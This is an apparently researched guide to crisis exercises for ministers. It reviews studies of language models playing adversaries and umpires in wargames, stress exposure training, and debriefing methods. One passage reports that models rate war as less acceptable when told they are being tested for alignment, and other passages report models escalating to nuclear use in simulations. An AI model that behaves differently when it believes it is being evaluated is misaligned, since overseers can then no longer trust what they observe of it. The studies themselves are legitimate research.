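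How convincing a simulated opponent must be depends on the aim of the exercise. Officials can practise asking what supports the attribution, or which substations the aid doesn't monitor, just as well against a crude opponent, but they need a convincing one to practise anticipating how a hostile state will react to losing its diplomats. A ministry could reasonably use a model for short monthly drills in checking evidence and save its human experts for one or two full games a year.

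### The Arctic game at George Mason University

*Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes a game in which the National Security Institute at George Mason University tested a language model as an adversary in November 2025. Fifteen serving defence attachés and senior military representatives from 12 NATO countries played the alliance, and an off-the-shelf version of ChatGPT played Russia. The crisis began when a Russian drilling platform, with a naval escort, anchored in Norway's exclusive economic zone near Svalbard.

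The organisers' prompt gave each Russian institution a weight, and the Putin regime had the largest. It also penalised escalation, based on the risks of NATO retaliation, Chinese disapproval and unrest at home. In each of the five turns, the countries stated their own priorities and then had thirty minutes to agree on a joint response by majority. If they failed, the alliance did nothing that turn, though individual countries could still act. The model produced one package of Russian actions per turn. A gamemaster checked each package for obvious errors but did not rewrite it.

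When Norway tried to board the platform, the model responded by blocking the approach with armed coast guard vessels, protesting to the UN Security Council, banning exports of Arctic crude oil and circulating staged footage of the boarding. Some of the attachés wanted to press on, while others feared losing the public argument. The attachés and four outside experts on Russia found the model's mixture of pressure and deniability realistic.

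They were less convinced by the opponent's temperament. The model never made a direct nuclear threat, never tried private contact between heads of state and never did anything disproportionate. One expert remarked that people don't always associate the words "logical" and "measured" with the Kremlin. Its plans also ran without the shortages, corruption and garbled reports that hamper real Russian operations. Some participants thought it increased pressure in small steps whatever NATO did, which in training would teach players that their decisions make no difference.

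Wolfe blames the prompt for much of this, because it penalised escalation and contained nothing about Putin's personality. A better prompt might help, but it wouldn't necessarily have prevented two factual errors that the gamemaster missed. In the first turn the model offered Poland better terms for Russian liquefied natural gas, which Poland does not import. Later it based a "Scientific Safety Zone" on a maritime safety convention that does not provide for one, as the Latvian attaché noticed.

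These verdicts are opinions about a single game. No human team played Russia for comparison, and the reviewers knew they were judging a machine, which may have made them quicker to call it too logical. Wolfe also states that the exercise was "neither designed as a training event" for the attachés nor an evaluation of NATO's decisions, so it can't show that the attachés would handle a real Arctic crisis any better. If it had been training, they would have practised against a Russia that never shocks anyone, which is poor preparation for a sudden nuclear threat.

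### The dispute over escalation

The Arctic model was arguably too restrained, but the best-known experiments have raised the worry that models escalate too readily. In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had language models run eight fictional countries, choosing from a list of actions that ranged from negotiation to nuclear attack. All five models they tested showed some escalation, and in rare cases models used nuclear weapons. In a policy brief on the study, Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) notes a 2021 finding that heavily automated wargames were more likely to lead to nuclear use.

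*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024), which compared models with people, is more useful to a trainer. Its final version covers 214 national security experts in 48 teams, up from 107 experts in the first version. In the game, the teams advised the US president during a crisis in the Taiwan Strait in which an American AI-enabled weapon misfired and killed Chinese militia sailors. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, all since superseded, played the same game separately, with each model simulating a whole team. GPT-3.5 took 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the humans did, compared with 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o.

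All three models were more likely than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to use the new weapon for automated targeting. More worryingly, GPT-3.5 fired at Chinese vessels more often when its briefing included the president's priorities, which were to protect American lives, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalation, in that order. Perhaps it gave more weight to protecting lives than to avoiding escalation.

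Lamparth and colleagues also describe the simulated teams' discussions as having a "farcical harmony", and found that filling a team with pacifists or with "aggressive sociopaths" made no significant difference to its choices. Brennan and colleagues, by contrast, report that characters could significantly change the course of their games, though they published no measurements of the effect. The results may differ because Brennan and colleagues gave each character its own assistant or role, while Lamparth and colleagues had one model write everybody's lines.

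In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three newer models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play 21 games as the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 or so options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. In every game, at least one side made nuclear threats or preparations. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield, in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. No model chose any of the eight options that were concessions.

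(Commentators often quote Payne as finding tactical nuclear use in 95% of games. In his main results, 95% is the share of games in which both sides engaged in nuclear signalling. Both figures could be correct if the quoted one counts games in which at least one side used the weapons.)

All-out nuclear war happened only three times, twice because of a rule that occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more extreme one to simulate accidents. Deadlines seemed to matter a great deal. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline, but the deadlines came with different scenarios, so Payne can't fully separate the two effects. The grid exercise also has a deadline, at 22:20, and an organiser might well copy it into the hostile state's instructions without expecting it to change that state's behaviour.

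Panda and Reddie think the text the models were trained on explains much of the escalation. The published literature on nuclear strategy is mostly about threats and resolve, with much less on how to accept a defeat or end a war. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it. If they are right, a model would tend to escalate in almost any nuclear game.

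League and Dawson, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, got a different result. They simulated a crisis between two nuclear-armed states with an old border dispute and let the models set their own goals. The states avoided war, though they carried out nuclear demonstrations. The researchers then gave one side, Red, new tactical nuclear weapons, and both sides again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. Finally, they told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms, and the models used nuclear weapons. League and Dawson suggest that escalation may come from a game's goals rather than the models' disposition.

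Each version had only a few runs, too few to establish even how often the models escalate. If a version had three runs without nuclear use, the true rate of nuclear use could still be as high as 63% (at the usual 95% confidence level). Lowering that limit to 3% would take about 100 such runs.

More runs of the same three games wouldn't explain why Payne's results were so different. His models chose moves from a menu, while League and Dawson's could write any move. His games also always ended with a winner, which gives a player little reason to concede. League and Dawson say they don't know which difference mattered. They propose running one scenario a few hundred times with one fixed version of a model, varying the goals and the form of the moves separately.

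Even that experiment might not refute Panda and Reddie. A model told to win may escalate because its training texts describe winning in terms of threats, and then both explanations would be right. The games also don't show that the models are unusual, because human players told to settle a border dispute on their own terms might use the new weapons too.

The Arctic game is consistent with both accounts, because the model did not start a war but had no defined objective and was also penalized for escalating. Wolfe recommends giving the adversary a clear strategic objective next time. If League and Dawson are right, that could make an overly cautious adversary far too reckless.

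Wording alone can also change a model's answers. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models to rate from 0 to 100 how willing they were to start a war, given forecasts of its costs and chance of success. Adding the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values" reduced the average from 20.7 to 7.3, and every model's average fell. The chance of success was the biggest influence on 17 of the models before the sentence was added, but civilian casualties were the biggest influence on 12 afterwards. Many organisers would tell a model that the crisis is an exercise, which might have a similar effect, though Chupilkin didn't test this.

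### Models and students in the same simulations

Few researchers have compared models with people in simulations built for training. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) does so with four simulations that instructors wrote for graduate students of policy and business in the United States. The simulations covered Greenland and the Arctic, Taiwan, the Middle East and an American wildfire. Each group of students played a country or organisation and picked economic, security and political actions from short menus. Six models received the same reading material and menus.

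The models made the same choice as the students 25% to 54% of the time in the first round and 16% to 33% of the time in the second. The menus had three to six options, so picking at random would match the students 17% to 33% of the time. By that measure, second-round agreement was about what chance would produce.

Solopova and colleagues conclude that models and people update their strategies differently as a crisis becomes more complex. A simpler explanation is that the students heard and discussed the first-round results before choosing again, while the published prompt requests both rounds in a single answer. The models could hardly react to results they were never given. The wildfire simulation, which had the highest agreement, also had only one round, so it raised only the first-round agreement figures.

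The comparison suggests that even when a model's opening move looks sensible, a trainer may not be able to infer much from it about the model's later moves. It doesn't show that the students chose well, or that a minister would have made the same choices.

### Models as umpires

The umpire may influence what players learn more than the opponent does, because the umpire's rulings determine which decisions appear to have worked. *Thumb on the scale* (Epstein, 2026) tested how consistently models make these rulings, using 378 player actions from nine scripted games. In these games, each player states the odds that an action will succeed, the umpire turns the odds into a target number, and a roll of a twenty-sided die determines the outcome.

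Epstein kept the actions and dice rolls the same and changed only the umpire. In one example, a player claimed a 60% chance of success and the die showed 10. The written rules set a target of 9 and added 2 to the roll, so the action succeeded. Gemini 3.1 Pro, ruling freely, set the target at 12 and added nothing, so the action failed.

Two models, Gemini and Opus 5, then judged the same actions again. They reversed 3% to 6% of their own outcomes under the semi-rigid method, which starts from the target set by the written rules, and 14% to 16% under the free method, which doesn't use that target. Switching models changed outcomes only about 3 percentage points more often than having the same model judge again, and nine games are too few to be sure of that difference. The umpire's method therefore seems to matter more for consistency than the choice between these two models.

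Suppose two committees make the same ten decisions and get the same dice rolls. If an umpire reverses 15% of outcomes at random, there is about an 80% chance that at least one decision succeeds for one committee and fails for the other. At 5%, the chance is about 40%. The committees would then leave with slightly different lessons without knowing that the umpire caused the difference.

Organisers might also not notice when language models acting as umpires change outcomes. A panel of four models changed 40 of the 378 outcomes that the written rules produced, but the number of successes rose by only 8 because most of the changes cancelled out. The panel's answers also did not show which rulings were doubtful. The models could answer "not sure" but never did in 1,511 rulings, and wide disagreement among them did not predict which outcomes would change.

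Epstein measures consistency, not accuracy, and a semi-rigid umpire could be consistently wrong. The paper has not been peer reviewed, includes no human umpires for comparison, and tests software from Epstein's own project. Its most practical advice is to count how many rulings a conclusion depends on. One finding from the nine original games rested on only 15 rulings in total, and its frequency changed every time a model judged the games again. In the grid exercise, whether the hospitals get their fuel depends on a single delivery time, which is another reason to fix that time in advance.

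### Testing a model before it trains anyone

The organisers of the grid exercise don't need to settle why models escalate. They need to know how one model behaves with one set of instructions, and which small changes would make it behave differently. A test could take a few days and follow these steps:

1. Write down what the model may decide and what it may not. It may choose the hostile state's reaction, for example, but it may not alter the cause of the blackout, the age of the data or the time that lorries take. Record the exact version of the model and its full instructions, and repeat the test if either changes, since providers sometimes update models without notice.
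2. Run each move at least 30 times with the same orders from the committee. Count how often the hostile state threatens force, cuts off the cable or gives away the answer. If something never happens in 30 runs, it could still happen in up to about 10% of games. Then run the moves on a model from another developer, because repeating one model won't reveal its bias.
3. Change the goals, one at a time. Give the hostile state no goal, then tell it to avoid war, then tell it to make the committee withdraw its accusation. If one of these produces an attack, the organisers need to decide whether the real government would behave that way, and choose the goal accordingly.
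4. Change the wording. Rephrase the instructions without altering their meaning, replace free moves with a menu, remove the deadline, and add or delete the sentence saying that this is an exercise. A model whose behaviour swings widely shouldn't play the opponent, though it may still be useful for drafting injects.
5. Change what the committee does. A conciliatory order and a cyberattack should produce clearly different reactions, which some of the Arctic players thought they did not. If the scenario copies a historical crisis, change the history too. In League and Dawson's Napoleonic games, France invaded Russia in 1812 whatever had happened earlier in the game.
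6. Ask people who know the hostile state to review a stack of moves, some by the model and some by human role-players, without labels. They should mark factual errors and implausible moves, and also list what the real leaders might do that never appears in the stack. The Arctic experts' main complaints were about things that the model had not done.
7. Appoint a human umpire who reads every message before the players do, and who can change it, discard it or use a prepared one instead. The umpire should note each change and the reason for it, so that the organisers can correct the instructions afterwards.

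The umpire can suffer from automation bias as easily as the committee. At minute 50, with seven people waiting, the umpire will be tempted to approve a fluent ruling that is nearly right. The organisers can check for this at the rehearsal by planting an error in one of the model's drafts, such as lorries that arrive in one hour instead of three. If the umpire misses the error, the exercise needs a second reader or fewer messages from the model.

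## Preparing participants to work under stress

An umpire may approve a fluent ruling because seven people are waiting, even when they know how to check it. Committee members can likewise ask for the source log in a quiet rehearsal, then forget that it exists when an ally wants an answer in five minutes. *Stress Exposure Training* (Driskell and Johnston, 1998) cites an experiment by Zakay and Wooler in which ordinary training improved people's decisions in normal conditions but not under time pressure.

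Driskell and Johnston's stress exposure training has three phases. Trainees learn what stress will probably do to them, then practise the skills they will need, and finally use those skills under pressure that rises in steps. Driskell and Johnston adapted the method from stress inoculation training, which therapists developed in the 1970s to help patients cope with phobias, anger and pain. The clinical version is mainly meant to make people less anxious, while stress exposure training is meant to keep them doing their jobs well.

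### Telling people what to expect

In the first phase, the trainer explains why the training is worth the time, often by describing a real accident, and then tells trainees how they are likely to feel, what will happen around them and what they can do about it. The trainer might tell the grid committee that their hearts may pound, that they may read the same line three times without taking it in, and that telephones will ring while they talk. The trainer might also advise the chair to stop the discussion if it gets stuck on one item and ask each member for a fact missing from the summary.

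People under stress often take a racing heart as a sign that something is badly wrong, and worrying about it draws their attention away from the task. In 1996, Inzana, Driskell and colleagues used a computer-based decision task to test a briefing that warns people about such reactions. Under high stress, people who had received the briefing felt less anxious and made fewer errors than those given only general instructions. A briefing takes perhaps ten minutes, so it is worth including even in a short programme.

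### Practising while it is calm

The content of the second phase depends on the job. Trainees may learn to notice a distracting thought, such as "the prime minister will blame me", and turn back to the next step of the task. They may also learn to control their breathing and relax their muscles. Driskell and Johnston report an old criticism that many such techniques make people feel better without improving their performance, so a committee should spend most of this phase practising its own work.

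Repetition helps people remember a skill they seldom use. In one experiment, people who kept practising taking apart and reassembling a machine gun after they had mastered it made 65% fewer errors eight weeks later than a control group. But people who have drilled one response may keep giving it when it is wrong. The committee should therefore drill its questions, such as "What supports the attribution apart from the summary?", rather than an answer such as "wait for the engineers".

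Members also need to practice deciding what to ignore. In 1972 the crew of an Eastern Air Lines jet became so absorbed in a faulty landing-gear light that they flew the plane into the Florida Everglades. A committee could similarly spend its last ten minutes arguing over the wording of a press statement while nobody sends fuel to the hospitals.

It is harder to say how thoroughly people should search for information. In a 1997 experiment, Johnston, Driskell and Salas trained some people to search systematically and compare all the options, and others to consider only a few options, evaluate information quickly and do little review. The second group did better on a task with time pressure and ambiguous data. Keinan's students did worse when they searched unsystematically, but they had no time limit. The grid committee can't compare every option thoroughly in a twenty-minute move, but it can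 make two or three checks that members have chosen beforehand because the results could change the decision.

### Why full pressure comes last

Trainees work under realistic pressure only in the third phase, and the pressure starts at a moderate level. A minister who is still working out how to read the source log has no attention to spare for a ringing telephone, so early pressure gets in the way of learning the skill. It can also damage confidence, because committee members who are overwhelmed in the first session may conclude that they can't cope. Driskell and Johnston cite research by Keinan suggesting that stress training works only when trainees experience some success.

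For the same reason, Driskell and Johnston don't recommend making training as frightening as the real event. A good simulation can absorb trainees even though they usually know they are safe. Driskell and Johnston also advise letting people on refresher courses practise the basic skills again before adding pressure. This would apply to most ministers, who may have gone a year without an exercise.

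### The Navy programme

In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft hit the USS *Stark* with two missiles, killing 37 sailors, and the ship never fired in its own defence. The next year the USS *Vincennes* shot down an airliner that its crew had mistaken for an attacking aircraft. McCarthy, Johnston and Paris trace the Navy's interest in performance under stress to these two incidents in *Toward Development of a Tactical Decision Making Under Stress Integrated Trainer*. The resulting research programme, Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS), studied both training and better displays for the teams that track aircraft from inside a warship.

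One training method taught team members to notice when a colleague was overloaded and to pass on information before anyone asked for it. In one version, leaders also gave regular short updates on how they saw the situation. Elliot Entin and Daniel Serfaty tested the method on teams of naval officers in simulated missions. In *Adaptive Team Coordination* (1999), they report that trained teams improved and did better than a control group. Driskell, Salas and Johnston got a similar result with three-person teams. They explained how stress affects teamwork, taught members to give one another feedback, and let them practise in a simulation. The trained teams kept a broader view of the team's task under stress and performed better than untrained teams.

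The grid committee could borrow the leader's update. Every five minutes, the chair would take thirty seconds to say what seems to be happening and what is still uncertain. Stating the uncertainty is essential because a chair who keeps repeating "we are under attack" will spread the decision aid's mistake. The Navy's teams had advantages that ministers lack, because they were practising a version of their daily work and the researchers could score their decisions against a known answer.

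The military still uses the method. *Toward Understanding Development of Team Resilience during Stress Exposure Training* (Johnston and Patton, 2022) studied US Army squads on a three-day course.

### How much the training helps

*The Effect of Stress Inoculation Training on Anxiety and Performance* (Saunders, Driskell and colleagues, 1996) is the main review of the clinical version. It pools 37 studies with 1,837 participants and reports each effect as a correlation, where 0 means that training made no difference. The effect was 0.51 for reducing anxiety about a particular task, such as an exam or a speech, 0.37 for reducing general anxiety at the time, and 0.30 for improving performance. If the trained and untrained groups are equal in size and their scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.30 means that the average trained person does better than about 73% of untrained people.

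That would be a worthwhile gain for a committee, but the evidence comes from only 11 tests of performance, only one of them outside a laboratory. In many of the studies, the people treated were anxious about things like exams, speeches or teaching.

Imagining the stressful situation reduced anxiety about the task more than acting it out did (0.61 against 0.27), but acting it out improved performance more (0.48 against 0.16). A trainer who judged the methods by how calm the ministers felt afterwards could easily choose the one that improves performance less. Extra sessions reduced anxiety further without improving performance. Performance improved less in larger groups, and the line Saunders and colleagues fitted to the data predicts an effect of 0.35 for a group of seven and none for a group of fifteen. There were too few tests to take these figures literally, but they are a reason to train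 the committee by itself instead of lecturing to a full hall.

The review can't support the claim that pressure should rise in steps, because too few studies had done this for Saunders and colleagues to examine its effect. The case for the third phase therefore depends on a few separate experiments and on the argument that beginners have little attention to spare.

A later review, *Pressure Training for Performance Domains*, covers people whose work is closer to a crisis. It pools studies of sport and law enforcement and finds an average benefit of 0.67 standard deviations after excluding one extreme result. (The earlier review's correlation of 0.30 converts to about 0.62, so the two roughly agree.) Both novices and experienced people benefited. The review also calls for tests of whether the gains last and whether they appear in real life. In *Stress training improves performance during a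 stressful flight*, McClernon, McCauley and colleagues (2011) randomly assigned 30 people who had never flown to learn in a simulator with or without stress training. Those with stress training later performed better in a real aircraft.

No organiser can predict the next crisis, so it matters whether people can cope with a kind of pressure they haven't practised. Driskell, Johnston and Salas (2001), in *Does stress training generalize to novel settings?*, trained some participants to work under noise and others under time pressure, then swapped the two conditions. In a second experiment they swapped the tasks instead. Participants kept the benefit in both cases. However, the researchers compared each participant's results with that participant's earlier ones, so part of the improvement may have come from practice with the laboratory tasks. Independent tests are also more valuable because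 the same few researchers developed the method and wrote the 1996 review.

Some evidence also suggests that getting used to danger can do harm. In *The psychology of escalating risk*, people walked along a virtual plank suspended in mid-air. Over time they took greater risks while their emotional reactions faded, and those whose reactions faded most increased their risk-taking fastest. Ministers who have ordered a cyberattack in ten exercises might feel less uneasy about ordering a real one. Organisers should check that a calmer committee still asks its questions, and should show it the consequences of its attacks.

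### When to trust experience

Some people seem to decide well in seconds without comparing options. In the 1980s, the psychologist Gary Klein interviewed fire crew commanders and found that they rarely weighed one option against another. A commander recognised the type of fire and so recalled what to look for, what should happen next and an action that usually works. The commander then imagined carrying out that action, and changed or dropped it if it seemed likely to fail. Klein calls this recognition-primed decision-making.

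In his best-known case, a lieutenant was fighting what looked like a small kitchen fire and ordered his crew out of the house because something felt wrong. The floor collapsed soon afterwards. The fire was in the basement, so the living room had been hotter and quieter than it would have been with a kitchen fire. The lieutenant knew from experience what to expect and noticed that the room was different, though he couldn't explain this at the time.

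Daniel Kahneman, who had spent much of his career documenting errors of intuition, worked with Klein to find out when intuition should be trusted. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agree on two conditions. The situation must contain cues that are regularly linked to what happens next, and the person must have learned those cues through long practice with prompt feedback. Firefighters and nurses can meet these conditions, but people who make long-range political forecasts generally can't. They also warn that confidence is a poor guide to whether an intuition is right, because people can feel just as sure when they have had no chance to learn the cues.

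A national crisis mostly fails both tests. A minister may serve for years and face one blackout of this kind, or none. Feedback is slow and often ambiguous, since investigators may need months to establish the cause, and retaliation against an innocent state may have no visible consequences. But some advisers will have relevant experience of smaller problems. An engineer who has restarted hundreds of substations may be right to feel that a fault looks odd, but that experience gives no special weight to the engineer's hunches about the hostile state's intentions. The chair can ask any adviser with a strong hunch, "How many of these have you seen, and how soon did you learn whether you were right?"

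Repeated short cases can supply some of the missing practice. In a tactical decision game, trainees read a brief description of a military situation, have a few minutes to issue orders and then defend them. Schmitt's *Observations on Nine Months of Decision-Making Training* (2021) describes running these games remotely for officer cadets after the pandemic closed their campus. It reports a trainer's impressions, without a comparison group, and was published by a training company that Klein founded.

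Eight fifteen-minute cases would fit into the two hours that one grid exercise takes. The controller could reveal the cause at the end of each case, and the committee would soon see several examples of old data or of three reports that copy one source. Those cues also occur in real crises. The cases should include real attacks as well as accidents, and some should come from historical incidents, since a scenario writer's idea of how a hostile government behaves may be wrong.

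When nobody knows the right answer, trainees can compare their reasoning with that of a panel of experienced people, as they do in the ShadowBox exercises that Klein's company runs. But few people can meet Kahneman and Klein's conditions for expertise in deciding whether to retaliate for a cyberattack, so a panel is more useful for showing trainees what information to ask for than for settling what to do.

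### The Nuclear Biscuit

A virtual-reality simulation called The Nuclear Biscuit puts a player in the role of an American president who learns that nuclear missiles are approaching. Sharon Weiner, a political scientist at American University, and Moritz Kütt, a researcher at the University of Hamburg's peace research institute (IFSH), designed it. In *A VR journey into the nuclear bunker offers chilling lessons*, D'Agostino (2022) recounts that an alarm sounds and a voice tells the president to follow a military officer. In the bunker, a clock counts down while advisers recommend three ways of attacking. The president has 15 minutes, and the retaliatory options would kill between 5 and 45 million people, according to IFSH's *15 Minutes to Save the World*. The simulation ends as an aide displays the codes needed to order the launch.

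Weiner and Kütt collected data between September and December 2021 from Princeton students and policy professionals in Washington. Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security, which helped to produce the simulation, does not say how many people took part. ISPR's *'15 minutes to save the world'* (2021) reproduces a Guardian report in which Kütt says, "Most people picked an escalatory option and only very few decided not to respond". A later seminar announcement from the Princeton programme describes one experiment and two controlled observations, and concludes that the results cast doubt on whether a president would decide rationally.

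The doubt is reasonable, but the choices alone don't show that stress caused them. Showing that would require a comparison group that faced the same options with an hour to think. The menu may also have influenced the choices. All three recommended options were attacks, so a player who wanted to wait had to reject everything the advisers proposed. And an attack that kills 5 million people can look restrained beside one that kills 45 million. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026), based on survey experiments with nearly 3,000 Americans, warns that people who would be appalled by a strike that killed thousands may support it when the alternative kills millions. The grid aid's ranked list could likewise make expelling diplomats look mild just because a cyberattack is printed beneath it.

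Students and policy professionals are weak evidence of how presidents would behave, because presidents have advisers they know, may have thought about the decision for years, and would believe the missiles were real. Weiner and Kütt also showed the simulation to members of Congress and more than 30 senior congressional staff in January 2022, but those were demonstrations. Global Zero, which campaigns to abolish nuclear weapons, paid for much of the project. Weiner said in Global Zero's *At Munich Security Conference, World Leaders Experience Nuclear Crisis in VR* that she hoped to raise awareness of the dangers of American nuclear policy as well as to study behaviour. A simulation that leaves people shaken may raise awareness without teaching anyone to decide better.

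Outside researchers have had little material to check. Weiner and Kütt deposited the session transcripts in April 2025 but delayed their release until December. A related paper was still a manuscript in February 2026, according to The Arithmetic of Compassion's *Charting a Path Beyond Nuclear Weapons*.

### Raising and lowering the pressure

Pressure in training should resemble the pressure of the job. Loud alarms suit control-room engineers, while ministers are more likely to suffer from interruptions and the thought of tomorrow's headlines. These settings would suit the people in the grid exercise:

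| Source of pressure | First sessions | Later sessions | Quick way to lower it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | No clock | Twenty minutes per move, then an ally who needs an answer five minutes early | Stop the story clock |
| Noise | A quiet room | A news broadcast in the background, then alarms as well | Switch it off |
| Interruption | Messages wait for a break in the discussion | Calls arrive mid-sentence, and some need an immediate answer | Hold all calls until the next move |
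| Public exposure | Nobody watches | Colleagues observe, then a role-player acts as a reporter and questions the chair | Send the observers out |

It is best to change one of these at a time and keep the evidence about equally difficult. If the organisers shorten the deadline and also make the decision aid less reliable, they won't know why the committee missed an error.

Some mistakes made under pressure are useful because participants can examine them later. Under too much stress, however, participants no longer take in enough to learn from what they did. Possible signs of this are that the committee stops asking questions it asked easily in the calm session, the junior official goes silent, or people keep returning to the same item on the sheet. Joking and arguing at length about the rules can also be ways of withdrawing from the task.

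A quiet committee may simply be concentrating, so the controller can check by pausing for one minute while each member writes down what the committee has decided, what evidence supports the decision and what would change it. If several members can't answer, the controller should remove the newest source of pressure and repeat the move. Given Keinan's finding about success, the session should end at a level of pressure the committee can handle. Nobody seems to have tested this rule on ministers, so organisers should treat it as a starting point.

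### Consent and stopping

Participants should know beforehand what kinds of pressure to expect, how long the session will last, who will watch, and who will see any recordings. Telling them gives away very little, because the first phase of the training already requires disclosing most of this. They can agree to surprises and false information in general without learning where the seeded errors are. Weiner and Kütt (2025) report in *Nuclear Biscuit* that every research participant gave written consent and that a Princeton ethics committee approved the studies. A ministry may not need a committee's approval for ordinary training, but it can easily get written consent.

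Officials may find it harder to decline to take part when their own minister is in the room. The organisers should therefore ask each person privately, offer another role, such as observer, without asking for a reason, and keep refusals out of personnel files. They should also ask about health problems that stress or a headset could make worse. The exercise should not include insults or threats to people's real careers or families, because these would add distress without helping anyone practise checking an attribution.

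Anyone should be able to stop the exercise with a phrase that can't be mistaken for part of the story, such as "stop the exercise". A minister may be too proud to say it in front of colleagues, so each participant also needs a way to privately signal a staff member who has no part in the exercise. This staff member can stop the exercise without the controller's permission, because a controller who has spent eight weeks preparing it will be tempted to let it run. If someone shows signs of panic, feels faint or asks to leave, the exercise stops at once, and a staff member stays with that person while the others take a break.

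## Reviewing decisions afterwards to reduce bias

By the time the grid exercise stops at minute 70, the seven players will disagree about who said what, and several will remember having doubts they never voiced. The debrief therefore starts with the observers' notes.

*Do Team and Individual Debriefs Enhance Performance?* (Tannenbaum and Cerasoli, 2013) counts a discussion as a debrief only if it meets four conditions. The participants work out at least some of the lessons themselves, the purpose is to improve rather than to judge, the discussion concerns particular events, and the information comes from more than one source. A minister who only listens to a consultant's verdict has received feedback but hasn't had a debrief. A discussion that feeds into personnel files doesn't count either. People who expect a penalty also tend to share less of what they know.

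### From the timeline to a rule

Debriefs usually move from what people expected, to what happened, to what went well or badly and why, and then to improvements. QIC-WD's *After-Action Reviews* (2021), a research summary for child welfare agencies, sets out this order. When a decision aid was involved, the committee also needs to separate what it believed from what it could have found out, so the grid debrief has five steps:

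1. Rebuild the timeline. The observers read out what arrived, who asked about it and what the committee ordered, with times. Players may correct facts but don't explain themselves yet.
2. Pick a decision and record what each person knew and believed when the committee made it.
3. Compare this with what was available. Some facts were in the room, some would have taken a telephone call, and some did not exist yet.
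4. Name the point where another choice was open. It should be a moment when a particular person could have asked or said a particular thing.
5. Write one rule to try next time.

Forty-five minutes is enough to review about two decisions, and one should be a decision that went well. In *After-Event Reviews* (2005), Shmuel Ellis and Inbar Davidi studied Israeli soldiers on a series of navigation exercises. Soldiers who reviewed both their successes and failures improved more than those who reviewed only their failures. The grid committee might review why it believed the aid's correct warning about hospital fuel.

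### What knowing the ending does

By the time of the debrief, players know what their decision led to, which distorts their memories. Before President Nixon visited Beijing and Moscow in 1972, Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students how likely various results of the trips were, and later asked them to recall their estimates. Their paper *I Knew It Would Happen* (1975) reports that the students tended to remember higher estimates than they had given for events they believed had happened.

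Knowing the outcome also distorts how people judge the quality of a decision. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988), Jonathan Baron and John Hershey described medical decisions to students and asked how good each one was. The students rated a decision to operate more highly when the patient lived than when the patient died, although the doctor had known the same facts in both versions. A committee that retaliates without checking and happens to be right may therefore conclude in the debrief that it decided well.

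Written estimates deal with the memory problem. At the end of each move, every player takes 45 seconds to write on a card the probability that the hostile state caused the blackout, the main reason for that figure, and one finding that would change it. A staff member collects the cards at once, so nobody can revise them. (Writing a number down may itself make players more careful, so a committee that uses cards in training should probably use them in a real crisis too.)

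The cards don't fix the judgment problem, because the people reading them still know the outcome, so it helps to withhold the answer for as long as possible. When the hostile state's team opens the debrief by reading out its response, it should report only what it did, not whether it caused the blackout. The committee then works through all five steps before the controller hands out the list of true and false statements. Many players will have guessed the cause by then, but they will at least have examined their reasoning before anyone confirms the guess.

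### The attribution nobody questioned

Suppose one run of the exercise began as follows. At 19:03 the energy minister read out the aid's summary, "probably an intrusion (high confidence)". At 19:06 the intelligence adviser mentioned last year's break-in. At 19:09 the defence minister said, "So it's them again," and the discussion turned to responses. At 19:12 the northern suburbs lost power, as the aid had predicted. Nobody had asked where the attribution came from by 19:16, when the chair ordered fuel sent to the hospitals and had the ally told that the committee accepted in principle its offer of a joint accusation.

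In the debrief, the chair says she was never more than half convinced. The facilitator hands back each person's card and writes only the seven figures on a board: 40, 70, 75, 80, 85, 90 and 90. The chair sees that she wrote 85. She doesn't have to tell the group, which may make her more willing to think about it.

The facilitator then asks what a person who wrote 40% might have known. The liaison official says that engineers had installed an update that morning and that she had assumed the energy minister knew. Reading out her name with her figure would have forced her to disclose this, but it would also have taught junior staff to write down safer numbers next time.

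Next, the committee lists what it could have had by 19:16.

| Information | Where it was at 19:16 | What it would have taken to get it |
|---|---|---|
| The original wording, which also allowed for a failed update | In the source log | Three minutes of one member's time |
| That morning's update | On the liaison official's card | One question from the chair |
| The aid's false alarms: it flags one innocent failure in ten | On the briefing card | A glance at the card |
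| The share of such failures that are attacks: about one in twenty | With the engineers | A two-minute call |
| Proof that the update alone can shut down equipment | Nowhere, because nobody had run the test | The committee could not have had it yet |

The last row keeps the review fair. Nobody could have known at 19:16 that it was the update, so it would be unfair to say, as someone will, that the committee should have realised. The committee can fairly be criticised for being 80% sure (the median of the cards) on the basis of a single flag. The probability calculation for one flag gives 32%, or 69% for a committee that had good reason to expect an attack. So 80% was too high, and would have been even if the hostile state had turned out to be guilty.

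In the review, the players discuss why everyone was so sure who had caused the power failures. Two members mention the correct prediction about the northern suburbs, which impressed them at the time, but a good forecast of where the power will fail next is almost no evidence of who made it fail. Last year's break-in was a reason for suspicion, but several players had treated it as a second confirmation.

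The committee identifies 19:09 as the point when it could have chosen differently. The chair could have asked what supported the attribution before turning to responses. The fuel order would have gone out anyway. The ally's offer did not lapse until 22:20. Accepting it three hours early gained nothing and made the committee more reluctant to change its mind later.

The first proposed rule, "be more sceptical of the decision aid", is too vague for an observer to check and could make people ignore the next fuel warning. The second, "ask about software updates", would help only if this blackout were repeated. The third is better: "Before any order that names a culprit, the chair asks where the attribution came from, and someone reads the source aloud." It specifies the occasion, the person and the action, and it would not affect decisions about the fuel lorries.

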